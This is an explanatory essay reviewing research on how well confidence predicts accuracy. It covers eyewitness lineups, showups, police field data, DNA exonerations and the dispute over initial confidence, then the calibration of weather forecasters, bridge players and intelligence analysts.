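The improvement comes from the lineup, because the witnesses' memories are the same in every column. The effect is larger when memory is poor. Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, tested how well students recognized faces they had seen only in grainy photographs. The students picked someone from a lineup 565 times and were right 180 times, or 32 percent. They chose a suspect, guilty or innocent, in 243 of those picks, so 74 percent of the suspects they picked were guilty.

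The fair human baseline for a speaker whose errors nobody screens is the figure that counts every error. When a friend or a chatbot gives a wrong answer, there is usually no list of known wrong answers to check it against, so the listener gets all 15 mistakes along with the 85 correct answers. To do as well as the police, a reader would have to spot five out of every six of a chatbot's confident mistakes without help. Some readers may manage this on a subject they know well, but they probably won't on a subject they are asking about because they don't know it.

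On this view, a person who says they are 90 to 100 percent sure of a face is right about 85 percent of the time. This is close to the result of the Konstanz quiz, where students got 87 percent of city questions right when they were more than 90 percent sure. Converting the pooled 97.1 percent back gives roughly 81 to 85 percent, depending on lineup size. Wixted and Wells also averaged the 15 calibration curves, counting filler picks as errors, and describe the result as almost perfect calibration. But witnesses were somewhat overconfident at the top of the scale.

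Other experiments had worse results. A 2014 court brief by the American Psychological Association cites one in which as many as 40 percent of the witnesses who picked someone were mistaken, yet said they were 90 to 100 percent confident.

Brewer and Wells's figure also depends on their base rate of 50 percent. Suppose only a fifth of the lineups had contained the culprit and the witnesses had behaved in the same way. For witnesses who were 90 to 100 percent confident, the odds of being right would fall from 5.62 to 1.41, so only 58 percent of their picks would be correct. With six faces in each lineup, 89 percent of the suspects they picked would still be guilty, so screening hides much of the drop in accuracy that a low base rate causes.

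### Pristine conditions

The 97 percent figure applies to what Wixted and Wells call pristine conditions. The lineup contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out. The officer doesn't know which person is the suspect (a "double-blind" lineup), warns the witness that the culprit may not be there, and records the witness's confidence immediately. These rules go back to *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998), a review for the American Psychology/Law Society that compared a lineup to a scientific experiment. The officer is the experimenter, and the hypothesis is that the suspect did it. A lineup made up entirely of suspects is a poor experiment because no one in it is known to be innocent, so no choice can be recognized as a mistake.

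Signal detection theory, which Ferrell applied to quiz answers, can explain why confidence predicts accuracy under these conditions. Each face produces some feeling of a match with the witness's memory, and the culprit's face usually produces the strongest. Witnesses pick a face if the match feels strong enough, and they need a stronger match to report higher confidence. In Wixted and Wells's illustration, 37 percent of witnesses shown the culprit pick him with high confidence, while 2 percent of those shown an innocent suspect pick that suspect with high confidence. At low confidence, the figures are 13 and 9 percent. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, 95 percent of the suspects picked with high confidence are guilty (37 of 39), compared with 59 percent of those picked with low confidence (13 of 22).

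The explanation assumes that the feeling of a match comes only from the witness's memory of the crime. Anything else that makes a face feel familiar, or makes the witness more confident, will weaken the link between confidence and accuracy.

### Unfair lineups

In an unfair lineup, the suspect resembles the culprit noticeably more than the fillers do. A witness who remembers a tall man with a moustache may pick the only lineup member who fits that description, even if he is innocent. Wixted and Wells reanalyzed five experiments with unfair lineups. Two of the experiments also included fair lineups for comparison.

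| What made the suspect stand out | High-confidence suspects guilty, unfair lineup | Same, fair lineup |
|---|---|---|
| The innocent suspect looked more like the culprit than the fillers did | 88% | – |
| The researchers chose the best-matching face as the innocent suspect | 85% | – |
| The "innocent suspect" was the culprit's own photo, slightly altered | about 70% | – |
| The other faces were weak alternatives to the suspect | 80% | 100% |
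| Only the suspect had the culprit's distinctive feature, such as a black eye | about 66% | about 86% |

In unfair lineups, witnesses who make a mistake mostly pick the suspect, so discarding the filler picks no longer removes most of the errors. An unfair lineup can also raise witnesses' confidence. In a 2011 experiment by Charman, Wells and Joy, adding fillers who looked nothing like the culprit made witnesses more confident when they wrongly chose an innocent person who did resemble him.

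The 86 percent in the last row came from fair lineups, yet it is well below the usual 95 percent or so. Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason for the gap, and they conclude that researchers don't fully understand what determines the accuracy of very confident witnesses.

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, read the same results more optimistically. They agree that high-confidence accuracy is lower in unfair lineups, but note that it is still clearly higher than low-confidence accuracy. Jurors told to ignore confidence whenever the police had broken a rule would lose useful information. This seems right for discrimination, since a confident witness is still more likely to be right than a hesitant one. But a juror who applies the usual 97 percent accuracy of confident witnesses to an unfair lineup will greatly overestimate the chance that the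 witness is right.

### Feedback and lineup administrators

Wells and Bradfield showed in 1998 that an encouraging remark after the choice can also raise a witness's confidence. The increase of about one standard deviation given in the first section comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Steblay, Wells and Douglass, which found that such remarks also changed witnesses' reports of how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. A juror who checked a witness's confidence against these details would find that they agreed, because the same remark had changed all of them.

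Witnesses can't correct for this by thinking about it. Most of Wells and Bradfield's witnesses said the remark had not influenced their answer, but it had affected them as much as it affected those who said it had.

An invented example shows the effect of a shift of one standard deviation. In it, the confidence of mistaken witnesses follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and anyone at 80 or above counts as "highly confident". About 7 percent of the mistaken witnesses qualify before the remark, and about 31 percent do after it raises their average to 70. Accurate witnesses have the same standard deviation, but the remark raises their average from 70 to 80, so the share who are highly confident increases from 31 to 50 percent. If there are equal numbers of accurate and mistaken witnesses, 82 percent of the highly confident ones are accurate before the remark,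 but only 62 percent are after it.

A lineup administrator can also raise a witness's confidence unintentionally, even without speaking. In 2001, Garrioch and Brimacombe randomly assigned people to be witnesses or lineup administrators. They led some administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position and told the others nothing. The culprit was never in the lineup. Witnesses who picked the person their administrator believed to be guilty were much more confident than witnesses whose administrators had no expectation. The administrators were told to stick to a script, but video recordings showed that their behavior after the choice varied with what they expected. All the administrators believed that they had given no feedback, and 95 percent of the witnesses believed that they had received none.

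A blind administrator, who doesn't know which person is the suspect, can't give this kind of feedback. In a 2012 experiment by Dysart, Lawson and Rainey, even telling mistaken witnesses "you have been a really great witness" raised their confidence, but not when they knew that the administrator was blind.

Confidence can remain useful even when an administrator influences the witness. Mickes and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Clark and others, in which administrators who knew the suspect steered witnesses towards him. Witnesses steered to a guilty suspect were as confident as usual, while those steered to an innocent one were less confident, so their confidence was still a clue that they were wrong. Timing may explain the difference from Garrioch and Brimacombe's experiment. Steering happens before the choice, when a witness can still notice that the face doesn't match their memory,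 but Garrioch and Brimacombe's witnesses had already chosen, and the administrator's reaction looked like confirmation.

Some of the other rules may matter less. Mickes and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers warned only some witnesses that the culprit might not be in the lineup. In both groups, 93 percent of the suspects picked were guilty. The warning makes witnesses less likely to choose anyone, but it has little effect on how accurate their choices are. Mickes and colleagues also note that the recommended procedures keep changing. Around 2011, many researchers would have recommended showing the faces one at a time, but by 2017 the US Department of Justice was suggesting that this may make identifications less accurate.

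### Poor views and long delays

Courts have often told jurors to be wary of witnesses who saw the culprit briefly or long ago. Those conditions make memory worse, but they may not make a confident witness less reliable. Palmer, Brewer, Weber and Nagesh (2013) varied whether witnesses saw the culprit for 5 or 90 seconds, and whether they saw the lineup immediately or a week later. Witnesses in the worse conditions made more errors overall, and fewer of them were highly confident, presumably because they could tell that no face strongly matched their memory. But high-confidence identifications were about equally accurate in all conditions. Other experiments found the same when a weapon was present and when the culprit was of a different race from the witness.

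The pattern has exceptions. In a 2014 experiment, Lampinen and others asked people to recognize faces they had seen from various distances. Accuracy at high confidence was always below 90 percent and fell to about 70 percent at the longest distances, although participants judged single faces, not lineups. Carlson and colleagues cite experiments in which confident witnesses were less accurate if they were poor at recognizing faces, had slept badly the night before the crime or already knew the innocent suspect's face. In their own pilot experiment, the most confident identifications were 97 percent accurate when students had seen a face for five seconds and 92 percent accurate when they had seen it for one second. Witnesses seem to adjust their confidence to the quality of their memory, but sometimes not by enough.

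In a showup, police show the witness one person instead of a lineup. According to *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, very confident identifications from showups are generally less accurate than those from lineups. One proposed reason is that witnesses can see from a lineup which features to ignore. If all six men have short dark hair, the witness can't use it to pick out the culprit, but a witness who sees only one man may count his short dark hair as evidence against him.

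### Confident rejections

Confidence predicts accuracy less well when a witness says that the culprit isn't in the lineup. The correlations, Brewer and Wells's calibration curves, and all four of Carlson and colleagues' experiments show this. In the second main experiment, 93 percent of suspects picked with high confidence were guilty, compared with 66 percent of those picked with low confidence. The accuracy of rejections was 81 percent at one end of the confidence range and 74 percent at the other.

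A likely reason is that witnesses pick someone when one face matches their memory well, but reject a lineup when none of several faces does. They may find no good match because the culprit isn't there or because they have forgotten him, and these can feel the same.

A rejection is still evidence that the suspect is innocent, because witnesses reject lineups more often when the culprit is absent. In one experiment that Wixted and Wells analyzed, high-confidence rejections were the strongest evidence of innocence. A filler pick also suggests that the suspect is innocent, since the witness has found someone who looks more like the culprit than the suspect does. But in a 2012 survey, 37 percent of American police agencies said they wrote no report of a lineup if the witness didn't identify the suspect.

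### Response time

Accurate witnesses also tend to choose faster. One theory is that witnesses accumulate evidence for each face until they have enough to decide. Those who remember the culprit well reach that point sooner than those whose weak memory makes several faces seem plausible.

In 2002, Dunning and Perretta proposed that identifications made within about 10 to 12 seconds are nearly 90 percent accurate. *Eyewitness identification accuracy and response latency (2006)* found that the best cutoff between fast, accurate choices and slow, mistaken ones changed with the delay before the lineup and the number of faces in it, and that the fast choices were much less accurate than Dunning and Perretta had reported. According to Carlson and colleagues, the best cutoff in one experiment was 13 seconds with no delay and 36 seconds after a 15-minute delay. Police would need to know which cutoff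 applied before they could judge an identification by its speed.

Carlson and colleagues directly compared response time with confidence in a pilot and three experiments with a total of 456 students. They registered the design and predictions of each in advance. A student saw a photograph of a man with an angry expression, usually for one or five seconds, then spent a minute or two on another task. Next, the student saw either a lineup or one person and judged whether the same man, now with a neutral expression, was shown. Each student did this 36 or 40 times, which gave far more data than a single staged crime would.

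The researchers grouped decisions by confidence or by speed, and the table gives the accuracy of the least and most accurate groups. For identifications, accuracy is the share of picked suspects who were guilty.

| | Identifications by confidence | Identifications by speed | Rejections by confidence | Rejections by speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 61–95% | 78–93% | 73–94% | 86–88% |
| Experiment 1 | 64–96% | 78–91% | 77–92% | 83–87% |
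| Experiment 2 | 66–93% | 74–86% | 74–81% | 76–77% |
| Experiment 3 | 69–93% | 76–79% | 60–73% | 64–68% |

Confidence separated accurate decisions from mistaken ones better than speed did in every experiment. In Experiment 3, where the researchers made some of the original photographs blurry or grainy, speed alone was almost useless for judging identifications, but it still added some information when combined with confidence. In the first two main experiments, fast and highly confident identifications were the most accurate, so a highly confident identification deserves less trust if it was slow.

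These students recognized photographs after a minute or two, and they knew a test was coming in every round. The experiments are good evidence about the relative value of confidence and speed, but the exact percentages may not apply to someone who has just watched a robbery. Seale-Carlisle et al. stress that both signals are informative only if someone records them at the first lineup. Speed is also hard to define outside the laboratory. If an officer drives a suspect past a witness, it isn't clear when the decision began.

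### Witnesses' own words

Most of the witnesses described so far gave their confidence as a number, but real witnesses often express it in their own words. Arndorfer and Charman (2022), in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, note that older guidelines told police to record those words, while newer ones recommend a scale made of words or numbers. They reviewed the few existing studies and collected new data to compare the methods. In 2017, Wixted and Wells had listed the choice as a question for future research because no study in a police department had compared the methods.

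Suspect-identification accuracy makes the comparison possible because it doesn't require percentages. A researcher can sort witnesses' statements into "weak", "moderate" and "strong" confidence, then count how many of the identified suspects in each group are guilty. But as with the word "likely" in quizzes, the person sorting may not understand a phrase as the witness meant it.

Witnesses' descriptions of how they decided may also help predict accuracy. Mansour, Beaudry and colleagues (2024), in *Eyewitness Decision Processes*, showed people a video of a crime and a lineup, then asked 17 questions about their decision. Among the 391 who picked someone, the answers fell into three groups, which broadly reflected an automatic response, a comparison between the faces, and a judgment of one face on its own merits. Scores for the first two improved predictions of accuracy beyond confidence and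 response time alone.

### Judging a single witness

These percentages describe groups of witnesses, but a juror has to judge one person. The psychologists Sauer, Palmer and Brewer have cautioned against applying group figures directly to individuals. Even if 97 percent of highly confident witnesses in a set of experiments picked a guilty suspect, a particular confident witness may not have a 97 percent chance of being right. She may be bad at recognizing faces, or the lineup may have been unfair in a way nobody noticed. The base rate of guilty suspects in her town's lineups may also be lower than the 50 percent in the laboratory.

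The share of confidently identified defendants who are guilty also depends on which cases go to trial. Wixted and Wells give an example with 10,000 highly confident identifications, of which 2 percent are mistaken. Suppose all 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial, while 97 percent of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty. Only 294 guilty suspects then go to trial, so 494 defendants face a jury and just 60 percent of them are guilty, going by the identification alone, even though the witnesses were right 98 percent of the time. With other plausible assumptions, including a higher chance that prosecutors take up the guilty cases, Wixted and Wells get 96 percent.

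## Police records and wrongful convictions

Police files record the decisions of real victims and bystanders, but they don't establish which suspects were guilty. A conviction doesn't prove guilt, because the identification may have convinced the jury. Researchers can be certain a witness was wrong only when the witness picked a filler, a lineup member known to be innocent.

### Estimating accuracy from filler picks

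Filler picks are enough to estimate how reliable eyewitness identifications are. *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 348 photo lineups from robberies that the Houston Police Department investigated in 2013. The lineups were double-blind and had six faces each, and the suspects were strangers to the witnesses. Witnesses picked the suspect in 114 lineups, a filler in 104 and nobody in 130. Those who picked someone rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

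The researchers first checked whether the suspects stood out. They gave 30 of the lineups to 49 people who had not seen the crimes and had only a physical description. These people picked the suspect 18 percent of the time, close to the 17 percent expected from picking at random among six faces.

In a fair lineup, a witness who guesses is five times as likely to pick a filler as the suspect. The 104 filler picks therefore imply that about 21 of the 114 suspect picks were guesses (104 ÷ 5) and that the other 93 came from witnesses who recognized the culprit. If half the lineups contained the culprit, about 14 of the 21 guesses landed on an innocent suspect and 7 on a guilty one. Innocent suspects make up more than half because every witness who picks from a lineup without the culprit is guessing, while many of those who see the culprit recognize him. About 100 of the 114 suspects picked were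 therefore guilty, or 88 percent.

The same calculation works at each level of confidence. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) gives the counts.

| Witness's confidence | Suspects picked | Fillers picked | Picks that landed on the suspect | Estimated share of picked suspects who were guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 81% | 97% |
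| Medium | 28 | 33 | 46% | 87% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 22% | 64% |

The top and bottom estimates almost match the laboratory averages of 97.1 and 63.7 percent, but the top one is more secure. In a fair lineup, 17 confident filler picks imply only about 3 confident picks of a suspect by luck. Even if all 3 of those suspects were innocent, 95 percent of the 71 suspects picked with high confidence would be guilty, whatever share of the lineups contained the culprit. At low confidence, 54 filler picks imply about 11 lucky picks among only 15 suspects. The share of those suspects who were guilty could therefore be as low as 28 percent, and the estimate of 64 percent depends heavily on the assumption that half the lineups contained the culprit.

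For a listener who has no fillers to catch mistakes, the relevant accuracy figure counts filler picks as errors, so it is again lower. Highly confident witnesses in Houston made 88 picks, of which 17 were fillers and about 2 were innocent suspects, so about 78 percent were right. The comparable laboratory figure is about 85 percent.

The case files offer a second check because investigators noted whether they had other evidence against the suspect. They had it for 97 of the 114 suspects whom witnesses picked (85 percent), compared with 67 of the 130 suspects in lineups where the witness picked nobody (52 percent). Among the picked suspects, such evidence was more common when the witness was more confident, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance. Officers may also be more willing to count something as evidence just after hearing a confident identification. A five-person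 research team reviewed the officers' judgments and changed a few, which made almost no difference to the results.

For 141 of the Houston lineups, the investigators also recorded how long the witness took, in five-second steps. Seale-Carlisle, Colloff and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence and Response Time as Indicators of Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, found that picks made in under 5 seconds were the most accurate. Among highly confident witnesses, those who took more than 15 seconds were significantly more likely to pick a filler than those who took less than 5. The pattern was similar among less confident witnesses, but it could have been chance. Response time therefore helps predict accuracy beyond what confidence alone predicts in real cases, as it did in the laboratory.

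Houston's witnesses chose from three levels of confidence. Quigley-McBride and Wells (2023), in *Eyewitness confidence and decision time reflect identification accuracy in actual police lineups*, instead studied how confident witnesses sounded in real lineups that police had conducted according to researchers' recommendations. They expected witnesses who sounded sure and decided quickly to have picked suspects more often than fillers, and they found that confidence and decision time did reflect accuracy.

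### How many lineups contain the culprit

The calculations above assume that half the lineups contained the culprit. Wixted and colleagues also fitted a signal detection model, which estimates this share from the data. Roughly, the filler picks show how often and how confidently witnesses choose someone they don't remember. If the suspect picks beyond those expected from such mistakes are mostly confident, witnesses' memories must be strong. If they still pick the suspect only a third of the time, many lineups must lack the culprit. The model estimated that 35 percent of the Houston lineups contained the culprit and the other 65 percent an innocent suspect.

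This base rate affects how far a jury should trust even a very confident witness. Suppose that half of 1,000 lineups contain the culprit, and that witnesses confidently pick 100 suspects, of whom 97.1 are guilty on average. If only a quarter of the lineups contained the culprit and the witnesses behaved in the same way, the number of lineups with the culprit would fall from 500 to 250, so the guilty picks would fall by half, to 48.55. The number without the culprit would rise from 500 to 750, so the innocent picks would rise by half, from 2.9 to 4.35. About 92 percent of the picked suspects would then be guilty, and the share who are innocent would have almost tripled, from 2.9 to 8.2 percent.

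The table applies the same arithmetic, which is Bayes' rule, to other base rates, starting from the laboratory averages.

| Lineups that contain the culprit | Guilty, if the witness is highly confident | Guilty, if the witness has little confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99% | 84% |
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
| 35% (Houston estimate) | 95% | 49% |
| 25% | 92% | 37% |
| 10% | 79% | 16% |

Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, use a 95 percent probability of guilt as one definition of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A highly confident identification would meet that standard on its own only where at least 36 percent of lineups contain the culprit, which is almost exactly the Houston estimate. Police can raise that share by putting people in lineups only when there is already reason to suspect them.

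Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the model can recover a base rate. They pooled 10,137 decisions from 13 laboratory experiments, removed the information about who was guilty, and mixed the lineups so that between 20 and 80 percent contained the culprit. The model's estimates were good when the lineups were fair, but poor when the fillers didn't resemble the suspect or when the innocent suspect looked more familiar than the culprit. The model also underestimated the base rate when the witnesses had seen a weapon. Most of the Houston robberies involved a weapon, so the true share of lineups there that contained the culprit may be higher than 35 percent.

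### Objections to the Houston estimates

Critics of the Houston study, including the psychologists Steblay and Wells, suspect that its lineups were less fair than they looked. An innocent person often becomes a suspect because he resembles the culprit, so he may stand out to the witness even if all six people fit the verbal description. Dividing the number of filler picks by five would then underestimate how often witnesses picked an innocent suspect.

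Wixted and Mickes replied with a version of the model that allows innocent suspects to look more familiar than fillers. When they fitted it to the Houston data, they found no sign of this bias. This is limited evidence, because they had shown that the model can detect bias by running it on up to 200,000 simulated lineups, and the Houston data had only 348. A laboratory experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells supports them more strongly. It used similar procedures with 6,230 participants, and the researchers knew who was guilty. About 97 percent of the suspects picked with high confidence were guilty, as in the Houston estimate.

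A second objection concerns witnesses who had a poor view of the culprit. In 2021, Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi sorted the same Houston cases by viewing conditions. Of the highly confident picks, 87 percent were of the suspect when the witness had a good view, but only 71 percent were when the view was poor. Wixted and Mickes found nearly the same drop, from 88 to 73 percent, between shorter and longer viewing distances in the Ayala experiment. However, the share of picked suspects who were guilty fell only from 98 to 96 percent, because most of the extra mistakes were picks of fillers. This is a good answer for a court, but if every mistaken pick counts, a poor view clearly makes a confident witness less reliable.

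Even the courts' measure, the share of confidently picked suspects who are guilty, falls at extreme distances. It was 89 percent in the Ayala experiment when participants viewed the person from 210 feet, and 63 percent in another experiment with a view from 20 metres and a harder task. Very few people were confident under these conditions. Only 19 of 1,194 participants confidently picked a suspect in the 20-metre condition, and Wixted and Mickes note that a few careless participants could have lowered the result to 63 percent.

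### Showups

Police often use a showup instead of a lineup. They find someone near the scene who fits the description and drive the witness there to look at him, usually from the back seat of a police car. According to *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups* (Amendola, Mickes and colleagues, 2025), 64 percent of American police agencies use showups, although many researchers and legal scholars advise against them.

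The Houston method can't work for showups because there are no fillers to pick, so every mistaken "yes" identifies the person in custody. Amendola and colleagues, in a project led by the National Policing Institute, an American research organization, therefore combined two studies. In a British laboratory experiment, participants saw an actor, worked on an unrelated task and then took a showup test. The researchers recorded their confidence and response time. The field study used records of completed showups in Hartford and Denver, where police had noted how confident witnesses were but not how long they took to respond. Raters with law-enforcement expertise scored the strength of the evidence in these cases, as a substitute for knowing who was guilty.

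In the laboratory, moderate and high confidence were associated with guilt, and in the police records with likely guilt. The laboratory result is firmer, because strong evidence isn't proof and because Hartford's chief prosecutor and police chief had helped the researchers find raters. The project also overlaps with the Houston study, since Mickes worked on both and Wixted reviewed the project's report before the team submitted it.

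Wixted and Mickes estimate that highly confident witnesses are right about 80 percent of the time in highly suggestive showups, compared with about 95 percent in well-run lineups. The showup figure is close to the result from Houston, where 78 percent of confident picks were right when filler picks are counted as errors. Showup witnesses may therefore be no worse at judging their own memory. Much of the difference may arise because a showup has no fillers, so every mistaken pick is of an innocent suspect.

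### The DNA exonerations

In 2011 the law professor Brandon Garrett published a study of the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after a conviction. Witnesses had wrongly identified 190 of them. Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of those 190 cases, and almost all of those witnesses were highly confident in court.

Many witnesses had been less sure at the start. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 64 of the 161 cases, a witness had first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 34, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first, and in 15 they said that they had never seen the culprit's face. Some cases had more than one of these problems, and 91 had at least one.

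The best-known case is Jennifer Thompson's. In 1984, a man raped her in her home in Burlington, North Carolina. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018), in *The new science of eyewitness memory*, recount what she told the police. When she picked Ronald Cotton from six photographs, she said, "Yeah. This is the one," and added, "I think this is the guy." When she later picked him from a live lineup, she said, "This looks the most like him." By the trial she was certain. The court sentenced Cotton to life in prison plus 54 years, and he served more than ten years before DNA tests cleared him.

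Gronlund and Benjamin see the case more as a failure to listen to the witness than as a failure of memory. "This looks the most like him" compares the people in the lineup and is only a weak claim to recognize anyone. Police and prosecutors can make a hesitant witness certain, for instance by praising the choice, as the feedback experiments show. But Thompson's words also show how hard it is to score confidence from speech. Within moments, she said both "This is the one," which sounds sure, and "I think," which is a hedge, about the same photograph. An officer who wrote down only the first would have recorded a confident witness.

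The exonerations prove that a witness can be sincere, certain in court and wrong. They can't show how often confident witnesses are wrong, because they include no correct identifications to compare with the mistakes. Suppose 10,000 witnesses are confident at the first lineup and 97 percent of them are right, while 1,000 are hesitant and 64 percent of them are right. The confident witnesses make 300 errors and the hesitant ones make 360. A hesitant witness is therefore twelve times as likely to be wrong, but someone who studied only the 660 errors would find that 45 percent came from confident witnesses, and might conclude that confidence means little.

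The DNA exonerations are also an unusual selection of cases. DNA tests are most useful when a stranger has committed a sexual assault, and many of the convictions date from the 1980s and 1990s, when police rarely recorded a witness's confidence. The cases also exclude any hesitant identification that never led to a conviction.

### The dispute over initial confidence

Garrett's figures are central to a dispute about how well a witness's first statement of confidence predicts accuracy. In 2018 articles, Wixted and his co-authors claimed that none of the mistaken witnesses in the 161 cases had been highly confident at the first test. They concluded that the witnesses' memories had been reliable and that the legal system had ignored the witnesses' doubts. Wixted told a New York jury in 2019 that 91 of the cases had a record of the first test, and that the witness was not confident at that test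 in any of the 91.

Berkowitz, Garrett, Fenn and Loftus object that there is no record of how confident the witnesses were at first in the 70 cases with none of the known problems. Garrett had only trial transcripts, in which witnesses recalled months or years later how they had felt, and the police had recorded the whole identification procedure in just four of the 161 cases.

Berkowitz and colleagues are right about the evidence, and "no confident errors" was an overstatement. The missing information may still favour Wixted's side, because feedback makes witnesses remember having been surer than they were. Some witnesses who reported no early doubts probably had them, and Berkowitz and colleagues accept that there may have been more witnesses with early doubts.

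They also accuse some researchers of preaching that "confidence trumps all". Wixted and Mickes reject the phrase and say that courts must judge each case individually and also consider the witness's speed and wording. Amendola and colleagues say the charge misrepresents the research, which reports only a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy. This defence is fair to most of the published papers, but Wixted had told the 2019 jury that confidence at the first test was the most important factor.

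Amendola and colleagues argue that critics dwell on the system's failures. They compare about 58 exonerations a year for violent crimes with about 184,000 convictions, and get one error in every 3,166 convictions. Their estimate counts only errors that someone has discovered and proved. In a footnote, they mention a study based on surveys of prisoners that puts the rate of wrongful conviction as high as 6 percent, about 190 times their estimate.

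Each side concedes a good deal. Berkowitz and colleagues agree that low confidence at the first lineup is a warning sign, and that high confidence has some value under the right conditions. In *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research*, which Garrett co-wrote, Seale-Carlisle, Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts and found that they now recognize that initial confidence from a properly run lineup can be informative. Experts had previously endorsed the view that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy.

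Researchers still dispute how often real cases meet those conditions. Berkowitz and colleagues point out that a witness's memory can change before any lineup. In their example, a shop clerk reads a newspaper report about an arrest, decides that the man in its photograph is the one who punched him, and then confidently picks that man from a fair lineup. They also examined 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses and found that in 46 percent, the innocent person first became a suspect because of something an eyewitness had said or remembered. How well confidence predicts accuracy may also depend on the witness. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident in their mistaken identifications, and in one study people who were poor at recognizing faces were right only about 60 percent of the time when they were 100 percent confident.

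Wixted and Mickes agree that such contamination can make a confident identification unreliable, and they say that the conditions they studied don't apply to most real cases. Loftus and Greenspan (2017), in *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, used a 2011 survey of 619 American police agencies to estimate how often police follow the main rules. About 84 percent of agencies warned witnesses that the culprit might not be in the lineup, but only about 31 percent of photo lineups were double-blind, and 16 percent of agencies allowed more than one suspect in a lineup. Police wrote down the witness's confidence for 76 percent of identifications and 44 percent of rejections. About a quarter of identifications therefore had no record of the witness's first statement of confidence, which both sides want juries to hear.

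## Track records of forecasters, doctors and other professionals

Police often fail to record how sure a witness was at first, but weather services have recorded their forecasters' confidence for more than a century, and researchers have compiled similar records for intelligence analysts, doctors, lawyers and economists. These professionals judge similar cases again and again, so researchers can use their records to test whether practice makes confidence a better predictor of accuracy.

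### Weather forecasters

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that forecasters attach a number to each weather prediction to show how confident they were in it. Lichtenstein and colleagues report his results for 1,951 predictions in an earlier, 1976 version of their review. His predictions came true 98.5 percent of the time when he rated them "almost certain", 93.8 percent when he rated them "normal probability" and 78.7 percent when he rated them "doubtful". His ratings put the predictions in the right order, but a listener who took "doubtful" to mean less than an even chance would have been badly misled.

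American forecasters began to attach percentages to their forecasts later, with mixed results at first. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities for 1,095 forecasts and overstated the chance of rain across most of the probability scale. Forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle did the same in 7,188 forecasts published in 1974. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that overstating the chance of rain is a natural way to hedge in public, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet. In another 4,138 forecasts, from 1962, forecasters were overconfident in both directions. It rained less often than they said when they thought rain was likely, and more often than they said when they thought it was unlikely.

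Whether rain forecasters seem well calibrated can depend on how rain is defined. For about 6,100 forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters counted a trace of less than 0.01 inches as rain. Their probabilities were too high, too low or very well calibrated, depending on whether traces counted and whether a forecast covered six or twelve hours.

The best early results came from forecasters doing their ordinary jobs. The US Weather Bureau collected forecasts nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968. In one set of more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead, the stated chance of rain differed from the actual frequency by an average of only 3 percentage points, compared with 5 points for forecasts two periods further ahead. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed forecasters' improvement to their years of experience with probabilities. Murphy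 and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American forecasters could give reliable (the meteorologists' word for calibrated) probabilities for both rain and temperature.

Weather forecasters may also avoid the overconfidence people show when they give ranges. In laboratory studies, between 20 and 50 percent of true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 98 percent of them. Some of the weather data that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed showed no such overconfidence, but forecasters gave ranges that were too narrow in a small experiment with 241 judgments about the next day's high temperature.

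Rain forecasts can be well calibrated without separating wet days sharply from dry ones. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* examined samples of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service and found them relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination.

### Bridge players and intelligence analysts

In contract bridge, a pair of players commits to winning a certain number of tricks, and playing the hand soon shows whether they can. In 1987, the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players for the probability that a contract would succeed. Experts were very well calibrated, and amateurs did worse.

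*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts rated the probability of each forecast from 0 to 10, and these numbers appeared only in internal versions of their reports. One forecast was that two countries were "very unlikely" (1 out of 10) to decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Outside experts later checked what had happened.

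The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of the forecasts. Their discrimination score, the chance that they gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, was also 94 percent. The two figures measure different things and match by coincidence.

Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

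Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

The analysts' score was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. The first term, uncertainty, is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate. The second term shows that the analysts removed 76 percent of that uncertainty by distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The third term measures miscalibration, and its square root gives a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between the stated probability and the actual frequency.

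Most of that gap was underconfidence. Events the analysts thought likely happened more often than they said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. Averaged over all forecasts, their probabilities were 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%. They were more underconfident on hard forecasts than on easy ones, the opposite of what quizzes usually show.

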